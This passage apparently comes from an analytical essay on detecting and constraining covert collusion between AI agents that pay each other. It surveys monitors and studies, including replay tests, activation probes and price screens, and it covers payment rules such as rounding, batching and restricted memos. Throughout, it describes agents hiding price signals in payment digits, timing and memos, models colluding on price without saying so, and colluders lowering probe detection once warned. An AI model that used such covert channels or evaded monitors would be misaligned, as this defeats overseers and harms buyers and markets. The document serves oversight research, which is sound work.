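Most of the oddities these tests find have ordinary explanations. The high-speed wallet that Bitquery found on Base would fail almost any test of digits or timing, but its traffic looks merely automated. Scheduled scripts can also look odd because they pay at perfectly regular intervals. Nobody appears to have measured how often such tests flag honest agent payments. The tests also miss any sender that exactly reproduces the pattern of honest payments.

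### Connecting payments to what another agent does

The receiver gives a monitor more to work with. If one agent's payments contain instructions, another agent's later actions should depend on them. Mutual information measures this dependence in bits:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

X is a feature of agent A's payment, such as whether its last digit is even, and Y is what agent B does next. The sum runs over every combination of the two, and the result is zero if they are unrelated. Suppose half of A's payments end in an even digit, and B holds its price after 90% of those and cuts it after 90% of the others. The mutual information is then 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 − 0.1 × log₂ 5, or about 0.53 bits per payment.

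If honest agents acted independently and the monitor knew which digit and which action to compare, its false-alarm rate would fall as fast as in the last-digit example, to about one in a million after 38 payments. The test would work even if A's payments matched the honest pattern perfectly, because the evidence is how B reacts to them.

However, honest agents often don't act independently. When the price of computing power rises, A may pay more and B may charge more, with no message between them. The monitor also has to guess what to compare, and short records produce chance correlations. With ten possible last digits and two possible actions, 100 observations show about 0.065 bits of mutual information on average even if the digits and actions are unrelated. Encryption would defeat this test. If the agents share a key, the same digit can mean "hold" in one payment and "cut" in the next,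 so B's actions no longer correlate with the digits.

An identity-shuffling test helps to rule out common causes. The monitor measures how closely B's actions follow A's payments, then puts each of the other agents in B's place and measures again. A real partner's actions should follow the payments more closely than the other agents' do, but if everyone is reacting to the price of computing power, B's result will be similar to the rest. A small market limits how much this test can prove, because with 20 possible partners, B will rank first by chance one time in 20.

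In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, published in August 2026, Mohamed Chahine Ghanem of Keele University proposes a detector that combines five signals:

- mutual information between agents' outputs and outcomes such as who wins each round of bidding;
- the result of shuffling the agents' identities;
- differences between an agent's text and normal text for the same situation;
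- the timing and rate of the agent's actions;
- patterns in the tools it calls and the data it sends to them.

A classifier would combine these five signals into one score, so colluders would have to suppress all five at once. The monitor would set the alarm threshold by scoring runs known to be honest and picking a level that only 1% or 0.1% of them exceed. The detector needs no access to anyone's model, so it could in principle work across rival companies. Ghanem plans to test it against an opponent that knows how the detector works and keeps rewriting its own code to lower the score.

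There is no evidence yet that Ghanem's detector works. Every performance figure in the paper is a placeholder rather than a measurement, as Ghanem states. He expects the detector to have trouble with agents that spread a message over several sessions, because each session would provide only weak evidence.

### Price screens

Competition authorities often look for signs of collusion itself instead of a message. They use price screens, which are statistics that tend to change when bidders collude. One of the most useful is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. It is about 9% for bids of $100, $110 and $120, and about 3% for bids of $115, $119 and $123. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway procurement, cites several earlier studies in which the coefficient fell while a cartel was active.

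Other screens measure the gap between the lowest bid and the next one. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) uses this gap to look for cover bids, which are deliberately high bids from companies that have agreed to lose.

Unlike most tests for hidden messages, price screens have error rates measured on real cartels. In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) used records from Japan, Switzerland and Italy for which they already knew who had colluded. They took groups of three firms that had bid against each other at least three times, calculated screens from those firms' bids alone, and trained four machine-learning programs to tell colluding groups from honest ones. The programs classified between 85% and 95% of groups correctly, depending on the country and the program. Bids varied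 less within colluding groups in all three countries, and Imhof and Wallimann suggest looking more closely at a market if the variation in bids falls to half its usual level.

Half the groups in each of these tests were colluding, far more than an authority would expect in most markets. If only one group in a hundred colluded, and the screen correctly classified 90% of colluding groups and 90% of honest ones, only about 8% of the groups it flagged would be colluding.

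Agent payments also lack some of the data that these screens need. The x402 ledger records what a buyer paid but not the quotes it turned down, so only a buyer that saved its quotes could compare them. Similar prices are normal in some of these markets, such as Solana's, so a screen designed for construction contracts would raise false alarms there.

A price screen can detect both tacit and coded collusion but can't tell them apart, so a positive result would not prove that anyone sent a message.

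### Replaying a decision

A deployer, unlike an outside auditor, can rerun its own agent from a saved prompt with one detail changed and see whether the agent acts differently. Kevin Denamganaï's *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (October 2026) turns this into a test for hidden codes.

He used the double auction from Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, reduced to three sellers, three buyers and ten trading hours. All six traders ran on a DeepSeek model. Two sellers, A and B, had private instructions that their bonus depended on their combined profit. In the markets with a code, B also knew that a message from A starting with S meant "hold your price" and one starting with L meant "lower it". A script had prepared A's messages, which were short remarks about the market, so the first letter had nothing to do with what the message said.

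The test works as follows:

1. Take the prompt that B received in a particular hour and run it several times to see how B usually responds.
2. Reword A's message without changing its meaning, which usually changes the first letter, and run the prompt again.
3. Sort B's replies into four actions: lowering its price, holding it, raising it or withdrawing its offer.
4. Compare how often each action occurs with the original and the reworded message. The distance between the two sets of replies is ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of replies that choose action a. It runs from 0, when rewording makes no difference, to 1, when the replies have no action in common.
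5. Repeat all of this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that sees the public history but not B's private instructions or notes.
6. Subtract the outsider's distance from B's.

Because a model's replies vary even when nothing has changed, Denamganaï also corrected each distance for random variation.

For comparison, another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read the messages and judged whether each market contained collusion. It saw only A's messages in one version and every seller's in the other. The table covers 50 markets, ten of each type.

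| Type of market | Gap between partner and outsider | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, A states its plan openly | −0.10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, and A also states a plan | 0.48 when they agree, 0.53 when they conflict | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

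The replay test distinguished markets with a code from those without one. In the first run of the coded markets, rewording changed B's replies by 0.615 but left the outsider's unchanged.

The model that read messages did badly in both versions. When it was given only A's messages, it answered "no" in all 50 markets, even when A announced its plan. When it was given everyone's messages, it flagged nine of the ten honest markets, because honest sellers also discussed minimum prices. It flagged fewer of the markets where the code was the only signal, and it never identified A and B as the colluding pair. A facilitator that used a language model to read memo fields could have similar problems.

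A deployer might not have needed the replay test. B's notes mentioned the code in all 40 coded hours that Denamganaï sampled in the first run, so anyone who read the notes would have found the code. The test would be more useful for an agent that writes nothing down, but Denamganaï has not tried it on a code that agents invented themselves.

It also misses some cases. Rewording can't remove a code that depends on what a message says, such as which topic A chooses to mention. Sellers that colluded only because of their shared bonus produced no gap. And if both copies of a model already share a convention, the outsider will react much as the partner does, so the gap will shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider that runs on another company's model.

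### Could the same test work on payments?

In principle, a deployer could replay a payment in the same way. It would take the prompt in which its agent saw a payment of 50.3 cents, change the amount to 50.4 cents, and rerun the decision. If the agent then bid differently but an outsider given the same change did not, the last digit probably meant something to the agent. Nobody has tested this on payments.

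Replaying the receiving agent with one digit of the payment changed would have some advantages over searching the ledger. The company that owns the agent could run this test without help from the rival whose agent made the payment. The test could also catch an encrypted code that mutual information would miss, because changing the digit should still change what the receiver decodes, provided that the replay includes the agent's key.

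Finding an equivalent payment is harder than rewording a sentence, because even a tenth of a cent is real money and an agent may respond to it for ordinary commercial reasons. The outsider helps because it should respond for the same reasons. But the deployer can't change some signals, such as whether A buys anything or which seller it pays, without changing the trade.

In the later part of Denamganaï's experiment, each hour tested required 46 model replies. That many replies would probably cost more than a payment of less than a cent, so a deployer would have to test a small sample.

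### Reading the agent's reasoning

Deployers can often also read their agents' reasoning. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) examined whether reading the reasoning would reveal collusion. They had nine models set prices for 300 rounds in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used, with two or three sellers. The sellers had no hidden code and could see each other's prices.

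Lee and Park compared each model's reasoning with its behaviour in two ways. They checked whether the factors cited in the reasoning as affecting prices and profits matched those that statistical tests identified in the data. They also checked whether the reasoning was as cooperative or competitive in tone as the model's behaviour. The table shows four of the nine models. Extra profit is on the same scale as in the earlier pricing experiments, and the match score runs from 0 to 1.

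| Model | Extra profit, two sellers | Extra profit, three sellers | Match between stated and actual factors, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 10% | 0.89 |

The other five models earned less than the competitive profit. GPT-5 described the factors most accurately of all nine models but still overcharged, while Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and had the second-lowest score. Accurate reasoning therefore does not indicate that an agent is competing.

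The paper's full title says that reading the reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The collusive Claude models stated cooperative aims and then priced accordingly, so a monitor looking for such statements could have caught them. The same monitor would have missed Mistral 7B, which earned more than the competitive profit without using any cooperative language. Lee and Park conclude that monitors should also check prices, and I agree that reading the reasoning alone isn't enough.

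The agents in this study were not using a code or hiding anything. An agent that did use a code might not mention it in its reasoning, even if it wasn't trying to conceal it. Lee and Park cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which researchers put hints into models' prompts. The models mentioned using the hints less than 20% of the time. The last digit of a price could similarly influence an agent without the agent mentioning it.

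### Looking inside the model

Whoever runs a model can also record its internal activity, or activations, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in them. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had instructions to steer the vote in secret. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on the other tasks in their benchmark, NARCBench.

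In one task, two agents playing blackjack agreed on a code in private. One then counted cards and used ordinary table talk to signal when its partner should bet more. The best detection method had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 on each of four open models. AUROC is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen colluding game higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Language models that read the table talk did much worse. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

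However, there were only 20 honest games, so even a probe that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate as high as 14%. The best way to combine the agents' scores also differed between models and tasks, so someone running a monitor wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

On less familiar schemes, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false-positive rate. Rose and colleagues also tested agents that nobody had told to collude. As in Cahyono's experiment, pairs of agents approved each other's work without being able to check it. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best scored 0.73. Only two of the 229 episodes counted as collusive contained any written sign of coordination, so someone reading only the agents' explanations would have missed nearly all of them. But some of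 these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded.

### Detecting the instruction or the decision

Every colluder that Rose and colleagues used to train their probes had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did, so a probe could have learned to recognise the instructions instead of the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused to collude. The published type of probe could not tell these refusers from real colluders, scoring 0.46.

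They then compared several detectors on 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 cases without it. Each detector had to classify each case before the committee voted, because the votes reveal successful colluders.

| Detector | Attempts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Published type of probe | 6% to 7% |
| Best possible reader of the positions agents took in public | 5% |
| Word-based classifier | 20% |
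| Language model reading the discussion | 10% or 25%, depending on the model |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% |

Monitors that read the discussion had little to find, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the option it wanted. The probe behind the 86% result relied mainly on the instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the text and ran the same messages through the model again, the probe's score for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe trained on free choices kept more of its ability, scoring 0.73, so activations seem to contain some information about the decision itself.

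Probes are more useful when an attacker has slipped in instructions, or when an agent has picked up a goal in training, than when the deployer can read the agent's instructions and doesn't need a probe to find them. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to collude and removed every mention of that goal from their prompts. The probe trained with refusers still separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, at 0.995. But at its old alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest committees, so a monitor would have to reset the threshold for each new setting.

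Agents that expect a probe may be harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents that someone was monitoring their internal state, one version of the detector caught 71% of attempts instead of 87%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the figure dropped to 55%, although adjusting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

If two purchasing agents developed a code through trade, a monitor looking for instructions to collude would find none. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, no better than guessing, on examples of collusion that had arisen without instructions.

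### Messages that bypass text

Some agents can pass activations directly to each other instead of writing text, which is faster but leaves nothing in the transcript. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for these exchanges and tested it in an auction where a group of bidders secretly tried to keep bids low. The monitor, trained only on innocent exchanges, checks whether the activations look unusual, whether they led the receiver to bid lower than it otherwise would, and whether they contain features that are rare in normal communication.

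The full monitor scored 0.993 when both agents ran the same model and 0.854 when they ran different models. Checking only for unusual numbers scored 0.758 when the agents ran the same model. Measuring the effect on the receiver was more informative, as in Denamganaï's replay test.

The monitor was tested under favourable conditions. Kaur and colleagues used one fixed code and told the receiver to look for a strategic meaning in it. The scores also include cases where the bidders colluded in plain text. To measure a message's effect on the receiver, the monitor needs a matching run with the message blocked or replaced, which only a platform hosting the agents could easily produce.

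A payment on a ledger contains no activations, so this monitor would not find a code hidden in prices. Probes are limited in a different way when rival companies' agents pay each other, because neither company can inspect the other's agent. If both companies rent the same model, its provider could in principle examine both agents.

### When almost everyone is honest

Even an accurate test will mostly flag honest agents if collusion is rare. Suppose a monitor watches 590,000 accounts and 20 of them are colluding. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag about 590 honest accounts. If it also catches all 20 colluders, only about 3% of its 610 flags are correct.

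| False-positive rate | Colluders caught | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 of 20 | 5,900 | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 20 of 20 | 590 | 3% |
| 0.0034% | 20 of 20 | 20 | 50% |

The first row uses the error rates of the probe trained on free choices. For half of its alarms to be correct, a monitor that caught every colluder could raise only one false alarm in about 29,500 honest accounts. Measuring a rate that low would take tens of thousands of honest examples, far more than any of these experiments had.

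This problem is worse for tests that compare agents with each other. A set of 590,000 accounts has 174 billion possible pairs, so a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 174 million of them. Longer records can quickly reduce accidental matches. In the example where B follows A's digits 90% of the time, about 70 payments would bring the expected number of false alarms across all those pairs down to one.

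But longer records don't help with honest sellers that are unusual, like the one described earlier that charges by exact usage. If one account in a thousand were like this, there would be 590 of them. Pairs that respond to the same costs will also keep looking connected.

A flag is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate further than as proof of collusion. A replay would be a good second check on a last-digit test because it fails for different reasons. If a seller's last digits are unusual but honest, changing them in a replay gives the buyer no reason to bid differently. If a replay caught every colluder and wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts, running it on the 610 accounts would leave about 26 flags, 20 of them correct. The 1% is an assumption, since Denamganaï tested only 30 markets without a code. To run a replay, an auditor would also have to identify the deployers and get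 their cooperation.

The fifth premise's claim about detection is largely right for outside auditors. They can catch carelessly designed codes in long records, but they would struggle to prove that a flagged pair of systems had communicated. The claim is weaker for deployers and model providers, who can replay decisions, read notes and use probes, though these methods have so far worked best on collusion that researchers set up themselves.

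| Monitor | Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Digit and timing tests | Careless codes in long records | Codes that match the honest pattern |
| Outside auditor or facilitator | Mutual information and identity shuffling | Codes in which a signal keeps the same meaning | Encrypted codes and codes that agents rarely use |
| Regulator, or a buyer that saves its quotes | Price screens | Collusion that makes bids unusually similar | Whether anyone sent a message |
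| Deployer of the receiving agent | Replay | Codes in wording, and perhaps in amounts | Signals in whom or whether to pay, and habits that copies of a model share |
| Deployer | Reading reasoning and notes | Plans and codes that the agent writes down | Anything the agent doesn't put into words |
| Deployer or platform that runs the model, or the model's provider | Probes | Agents with instructions to collude, or a goal of colluding from training | Most collusion that develops without instructions |
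| Platform that hosts both agents | Monitoring activations that agents exchange | Messages that bypass text | Codes in payments |

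## How payment rules can shrink the channel

A monitor can stop agents from using a code it hasn't found. If every payment has the same amount, settles at the same time and carries the same text, those details can't convey anything. The second half of the fifth premise is that the people who run and use payment systems wouldn't accept the burden of such rules.

In the 30-cent payment from earlier, the amount could carry about 10 bits (1,000 values within a tenth of a cent), the settlement time 4.9 bits (30 slots), and a full memo 190 to 260 bits. An agent that can alter its wallet software could hide far more in the random number in each payment order, and the rules below would do little to prevent that.

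### Coarser prices

If amounts must be in whole cents, 30 cents is the only option within a tenth of a cent of the price, so the amount carries no information. An agent could still signal by changing the amount by whole cents. If 29, 30 and 31 cents all looked normal, the amount could carry 1.6 bits, but a buyer that overpaid by a cent would lose ten times as much as the most it could lose when it stayed within a tenth of a cent. Rounding would also have stopped the spectrum bidders, who put their codes in the last three digits of their bids.

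Rounding payments up to a whole cent would be costly for small payments. The median x402 payment on Base is 0.6 cents, so its price would rise by two-thirds. Rounding to two significant figures would change prices less. Sellers could charge 0.60 or 0.61 cents but nothing in between, which would remove the 20 values that an agent could otherwise choose from. Many sellers might hardly notice, since x402 prices on Solana already vary little.

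Posted prices shrink the channel further. The seller publishes one price for everyone, and the facilitator rejects any other amount, including the overpayments that Base now allows. Amounts can then no longer vary from payment to payment to carry information, but the seller can still signal by changing the posted price. If it changes the price once an hour and can choose among 1,000 values, it can send 10 bits an hour, compared with about 600 if it could set a new price for each payment and received one payment a minute. Rounding posted prices to the cent would reduce this to 1.6 bits an hour if the seller had three normal-looking prices to choose from.

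Sellers could no longer offer private discounts, such as those for verified users. Jobs that vary in size would need a posted rate and a measure of usage that the buyer can check. This resembles Lampson's proposal that customers work out their own bills from published terms.

### Batches and delays

*AgenticOS* would hold an agent's outside requests and release them in fixed time windows. If payments settled once a minute, someone reading the ledger could no longer tell which of the 30 slots the agent had chosen. The 4.9 bits would disappear, though the agent might still choose which minute to pay in.

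An agent can still signal through timing in two ways when a facilitator batches payments. First, the seller sees the buyer's request arrive at its own server before settlement, which other observers don't see. To hide the timing from the seller too, the deployer would have to hold back the request itself. Second, the payment order contains validity times, which the ledger records to the second. If software sets each order to expire 60 seconds after the agent signs it, anyone can work out when the agent signed, so these times would need rounding to the batching window.

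Combining a batch of payments into a single transfer also hides the individual amounts. Sixty payments with 1,000 possible amounts each could carry about 600 bits, but their total has only 59,941 possible values, or 15.9 bits. This limits only what outsiders can learn, because the seller still receives every signed order. Sellers also wait longer for their money, and auditors lose detail unless someone keeps the separate orders.

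A facilitator could instead add a random delay. If the total delay varied unpredictably by up to 20 seconds, a 60-second window would have three reliable slots, carrying 1.6 bits. Security engineers studied this approach long before AI agents could make payments.

Kang and Moskowitz designed the best-known example, the Pump, at the US Naval Research Laboratory (*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, 1993). It passes messages from a less secret computer system to a more secret one. The sender needs an acknowledgement to determine whether to resend a message, but a malicious program on the more secret side could leak data by varying how quickly it acknowledges each one.

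The Pump stands between the two systems and works as follows:

1. It stores each incoming message in a buffer with room for n messages.
2. It sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay.
3. It sets the average delay to match how quickly the secret system has recently been accepting messages.

A program that slows down to send a signal therefore raises the average delay, which slows its later signals too. Honest users lose almost no speed, because the sender would have to wait for the slower system anyway. Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity at less than 1/n of the capacity without the Pump, where n is the number of messages in the buffer. If a conventional system could leak 100 bits per second, a buffer of 100 messages would bring this below 1 bit per second. They analysed three ways to attack the Pump. For the one in which the program signals by shifting the average,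 they argued for the limit but did not fully derive it.

The Pump's designers also warned against delays with a fixed maximum. If no delay ever exceeds 20 seconds, a program can signal without noise by waiting longer than that. The Pump instead draws delays from an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are rarer but there is no maximum. This is awkward for payments because orders expire. With an average delay of 20 seconds, about 5% of payments would miss a 60-second deadline. A facilitator would have to accept those failures, shorten the delays or allow more time.

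### Restricting text

The simplest rule for memo fields is to make the agent choose from a fixed list of phrases, such as "market data" or "computing time". With 16 phrases, the memo carries at most 4 bits. The rule also has to cover the web addresses that buyers fill in, or the agent could put its message there. Businesses could no longer write order details or explanations in the memo, though a deployer's accounting software could supply order numbers that the agent can't choose.

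A fixed list can also cause misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations may use the same field, such as "deadline" or "authorised", to mean different things. They recommend that organisations agree on definitions as well as a format.

If free text is necessary, another model could rewrite it. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested this on answers to general instructions and mathematics questions. They used several schemes to hide random bits in the answers, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the text, and measured how much of the hidden information a decoder could recover. With the best paraphrasing method, the schemes averaged no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, a 256-character memo would carry less than one hidden bit.

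Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of mathematics answers, but it cut the score for general instructions by 8%. Using GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time in October 2023. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker model for the rewriting because a stronger one might recognise a hidden message and preserve it. They also noted that a paraphraser may be unable to replace a specific choice, such as a large prime number. The same limit applies to prices, because rewording the text around a price leaves the number unchanged.

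Later work complicates the 2023 result. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that rewording disrupted signals that agents had already established. But all three pairs whose messages were paraphrased from the start still learned to communicate. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) used rewriting differently, training a small model to paraphrase text so that a monitor could also use the hidden information, while the receiver still gave the same answers. In a test about coin flips, this narrowed the gap between what the receiver and the monitor could learn from the text.

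A filter for x402 payments already exists, but it was built to protect privacy. Before a payment leaves the buyer's machine, Stantchev's software looks for personal data in the web address, description and reason, and replaces any it finds with a label. On 2,000 artificial examples, it found 83% of the personal data, and 97% of what it flagged was personal data. It caught every email address and card number but only 55% of names, because names in web addresses lack the capital letters and surrounding words that help software recognise them. The check took less than 6 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

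Stantchev did not test the filter against anyone trying to evade it, and a coded memo with no personal data would pass through unchanged. The useful finding is that software can check a payment's text without a noticeable delay before the agent sends it. A fixed list would be simpler to enforce than a search for names.

### What remains

The table shows how much each rule would reduce the capacity of the 30-cent payment.

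| Rule | Bits before | Bits after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-cent amounts | 10 | 0, or 1.6 if three prices look normal | Very small payments become impractical |
| Posted prices | 10 | 0, plus up to 10 whenever the seller changes its price | No private discounts |
| Settlement once a minute | 4.9 | 0 on the ledger | Sellers wait for their money |
| Random delay of up to 20 seconds | 4.9 | 1.6 | Slower purchases |
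| Memo from a list of 16 phrases | 190 to 260 | 4 | Lost business information |

Suppose a platform fixes the price and timing and removes the memo. An agent that can buy from any of eight equivalent sellers, or buy nothing, still has nine options, so its choice can carry up to 3.2 bits. If the platform instead requires a memo from the list of 16 phrases, the agent has 129 options, and its choice can carry up to 7 bits.

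A deployer could close these gaps too, though the drawbacks would be greater. It could have software pick a supplier at random from those that meet its requirements, but the agent could then no longer favour a seller that had served it well. It could also make the agent buy on a fixed schedule. A company that bought 30 cents' worth of data every hour but needed it only half the time would waste $3.60 a day.

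At 3.2 bits per decision and one decision a minute, leaking a private key would take 81 minutes. Leaking the one-megabyte customer database from earlier would take almost five years, but sending an instruction to hold a price would still take only one payment.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this is a general weakness of limiting capacity. An ordinary faulty program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record first. A capable agent can work out which fact would do the most harm, such as whether someone is likely to default on a loan, and spend its only bit on that. Cutting capacity therefore limits harm only if at least one of three things is true:

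- the sender does not choose what to leak strategically;
- the sender and receiver have no shared understanding of which fact the signal refers to;
- the remaining capacity is too small for even the most harmful fact.

The argument is theoretical, and the second condition may protect rival companies more than Schroeder de Witt suggests. Agents that run on different models have often failed to agree on a signal without help. But where two agents already share a code, payment rules can stop bulk theft far more reliably than they can stop price signals.

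### When the rules help sellers collude

But posted prices also make collusion easier to sustain, even without coded messages, because sellers can't offer secret discounts and can spot any price cut at once.

The effect would probably be smaller on x402, where the ledger already publishes amounts, than on card payments, which rivals can't see. A card platform could avoid much of it by checking prices privately and publishing only averages, after a delay. A public blockchain doesn't allow this unless payments settle in combined batches.

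Synchronised settlement could help or hinder collusion. Combined totals should make it harder because they hide individual price cuts. But a shared timetable also gives sellers a common time to act, so a group could raise prices together in the first window of the month. It could also help the sellers in the earlier example, who had to report good and bad weeks simultaneously. If all payments became visible at once, each seller could report by buying or not buying something in that window. No experiment appears to have tested whether agents would use settlement windows this way.

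A regulator worried mainly about leaked data would therefore have good reason to favour posted prices. One worried mainly about high prices might prefer rounding, which removes spare digits without revealing anything new to competitors.

### Identity and shared records

Other rules make it easier to hold someone responsible for payments without changing the payments. Reid and colleagues sort controls by where they can be applied: within the organisation that deploys an agent, through an agreement between organisations that share a market, or in the infrastructure the market runs on. Their framework draws on existing research, but they did not test the controls together.

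They recommend linking every agent to an organisation that others can verify. The auditor could then tell who owns two wallets. It would also be harder for one company to pose as many independent traders, or for a suspended agent to return under a new name.

They also recommend a shared log that shows whether anyone has altered it. Each organisation would sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature doesn't prove that a record is true, but it stops the organisation from later denying that it made the claim. For payments, such a log could preserve the text and individual purchases that the public ledger omits. Rivals could learn from the log too, so a platform would have to restrict who can read it.

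Companies usually benefit when their agents collude, so some controls work only if they are compulsory. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that markets require deployers to monitor their agents and share the results. The platform could then look for synchronised price moves that no single company would see, and halt trading if it found them. Reid and colleagues caution against training agents to avoid setting off the monitor, since this could teach the agents to coordinate in less visible ways.

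Two kinds of waiting period, proposed for other purposes, could each give a monitor time to act. A delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market gives others time to react to sudden swings, and a clearance period lets a company cancel a purchase it never approved. Nobody will review a payment of less than a cent by hand, so software would have to decide which payments to stop.

Verified identity can make one kind of monitoring harder. An investigator might pose as a colluding agent and see whether another agent responds to a suspected signal. Schroeder de Witt points out that this no longer works once agents can confirm who they are dealing with. A platform could still do it by issuing a few verified identities to its own investigators, though agents that learned of this might trust the system less.

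### Penalties that don't depend on finding a code

*Institutional AI* tested whether penalties could reduce collusion between language models. The models ran two firms that sold the same two products for many rounds, choosing how much of each to make. They could not message each other, but they could collude by taking one product each.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each across six combinations of models. In the first, firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion. In the third, a separate program enforced a "governance graph", a public rulebook that listed each firm's possible standings and what would move a firm between them. The program monitored quantities and market shares, and applied fixed thresholds without a language model. A firm that crossed them received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round,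 and eventually a suspension. The firm could return to good standing by competing again. The program recorded every step in a log that nobody could edit.

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written ban | 44% | 3.0 |
| Public rulebook with penalties | 5.6% | 1.8 |

The average score fell in all six combinations of models, but almost a quarter of the runs with penalties still showed strong or severe collusion. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

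The design rests on a simple condition:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the chance that evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected size of that penalty. If collusion earns a firm an extra $10 and the chance of a penalty is one in five, the penalty must be at least $50. If collusion goes on for many rounds before anyone notices, the penalty has to cover the extra profit from all of them.

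This approach suits hidden messages because the program penalises the result, and this requires no evidence of how the firms coordinated. However, the researchers scored collusion with much the same measures of market concentration and specialisation that triggered the fines. Firms that learned to stay below the thresholds would look competitive even if they had found another way to collude. The experiment also had clear benchmarks because the researchers knew each firm's costs. In a real market, a firm might specialise because it is better at making one product, and the same rules could fine it for that.

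### Who could impose the rules

| Rule | Who could impose it | How agents or companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded amounts, fixed expiry times, memo lists | Deployer, through its wallet software; facilitator, by rejecting other payments | Use a facilitator without the rule, or settle directly |
| Posted prices | Platform, for sales it handles | Trade elsewhere |
| Batches and delays | Facilitator, or deployer for its own agent's requests | Signal through requests that the seller sees directly |
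| Random suppliers, fixed schedules | Deployer | None while the deployer controls purchases, but it may not want the rule |
| Verified identity, shared logs, data-sharing | Platform, through its terms; regulator, where the law allows | Trade where no one checks identity |
| Fines and suspensions | Platform, or regulator under existing or new law | Return with a new wallet, unless identity is verified |

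Deployers have the most control. They have a good reason to use it to prevent leaks of their own data, but not to prevent collusion that they profit from. The x402 Foundation could write stricter formats into the protocol, and the operator that appears to relay most payments on Base could impose its own rules. But sellers can switch facilitators or settle payments themselves, so the operator could lose business if its rules were expensive.

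The fifth premise is therefore too pessimistic about platforms that can verify their members and set terms of trade. These platforms could remove most of the capacity for bulk leaks with modest drawbacks, mainly by restricting text and rounding prices. The premise is more accurate for short signals and for open networks, where Reid and colleagues find that no central party has the authority to issue identities or set rules for everyone. A careful company can restrict its own agents to trusted services and cap what they spend with strangers, but it can't stop two other companies' agents from paying each other directly, whenever and in whatever amounts they choose.
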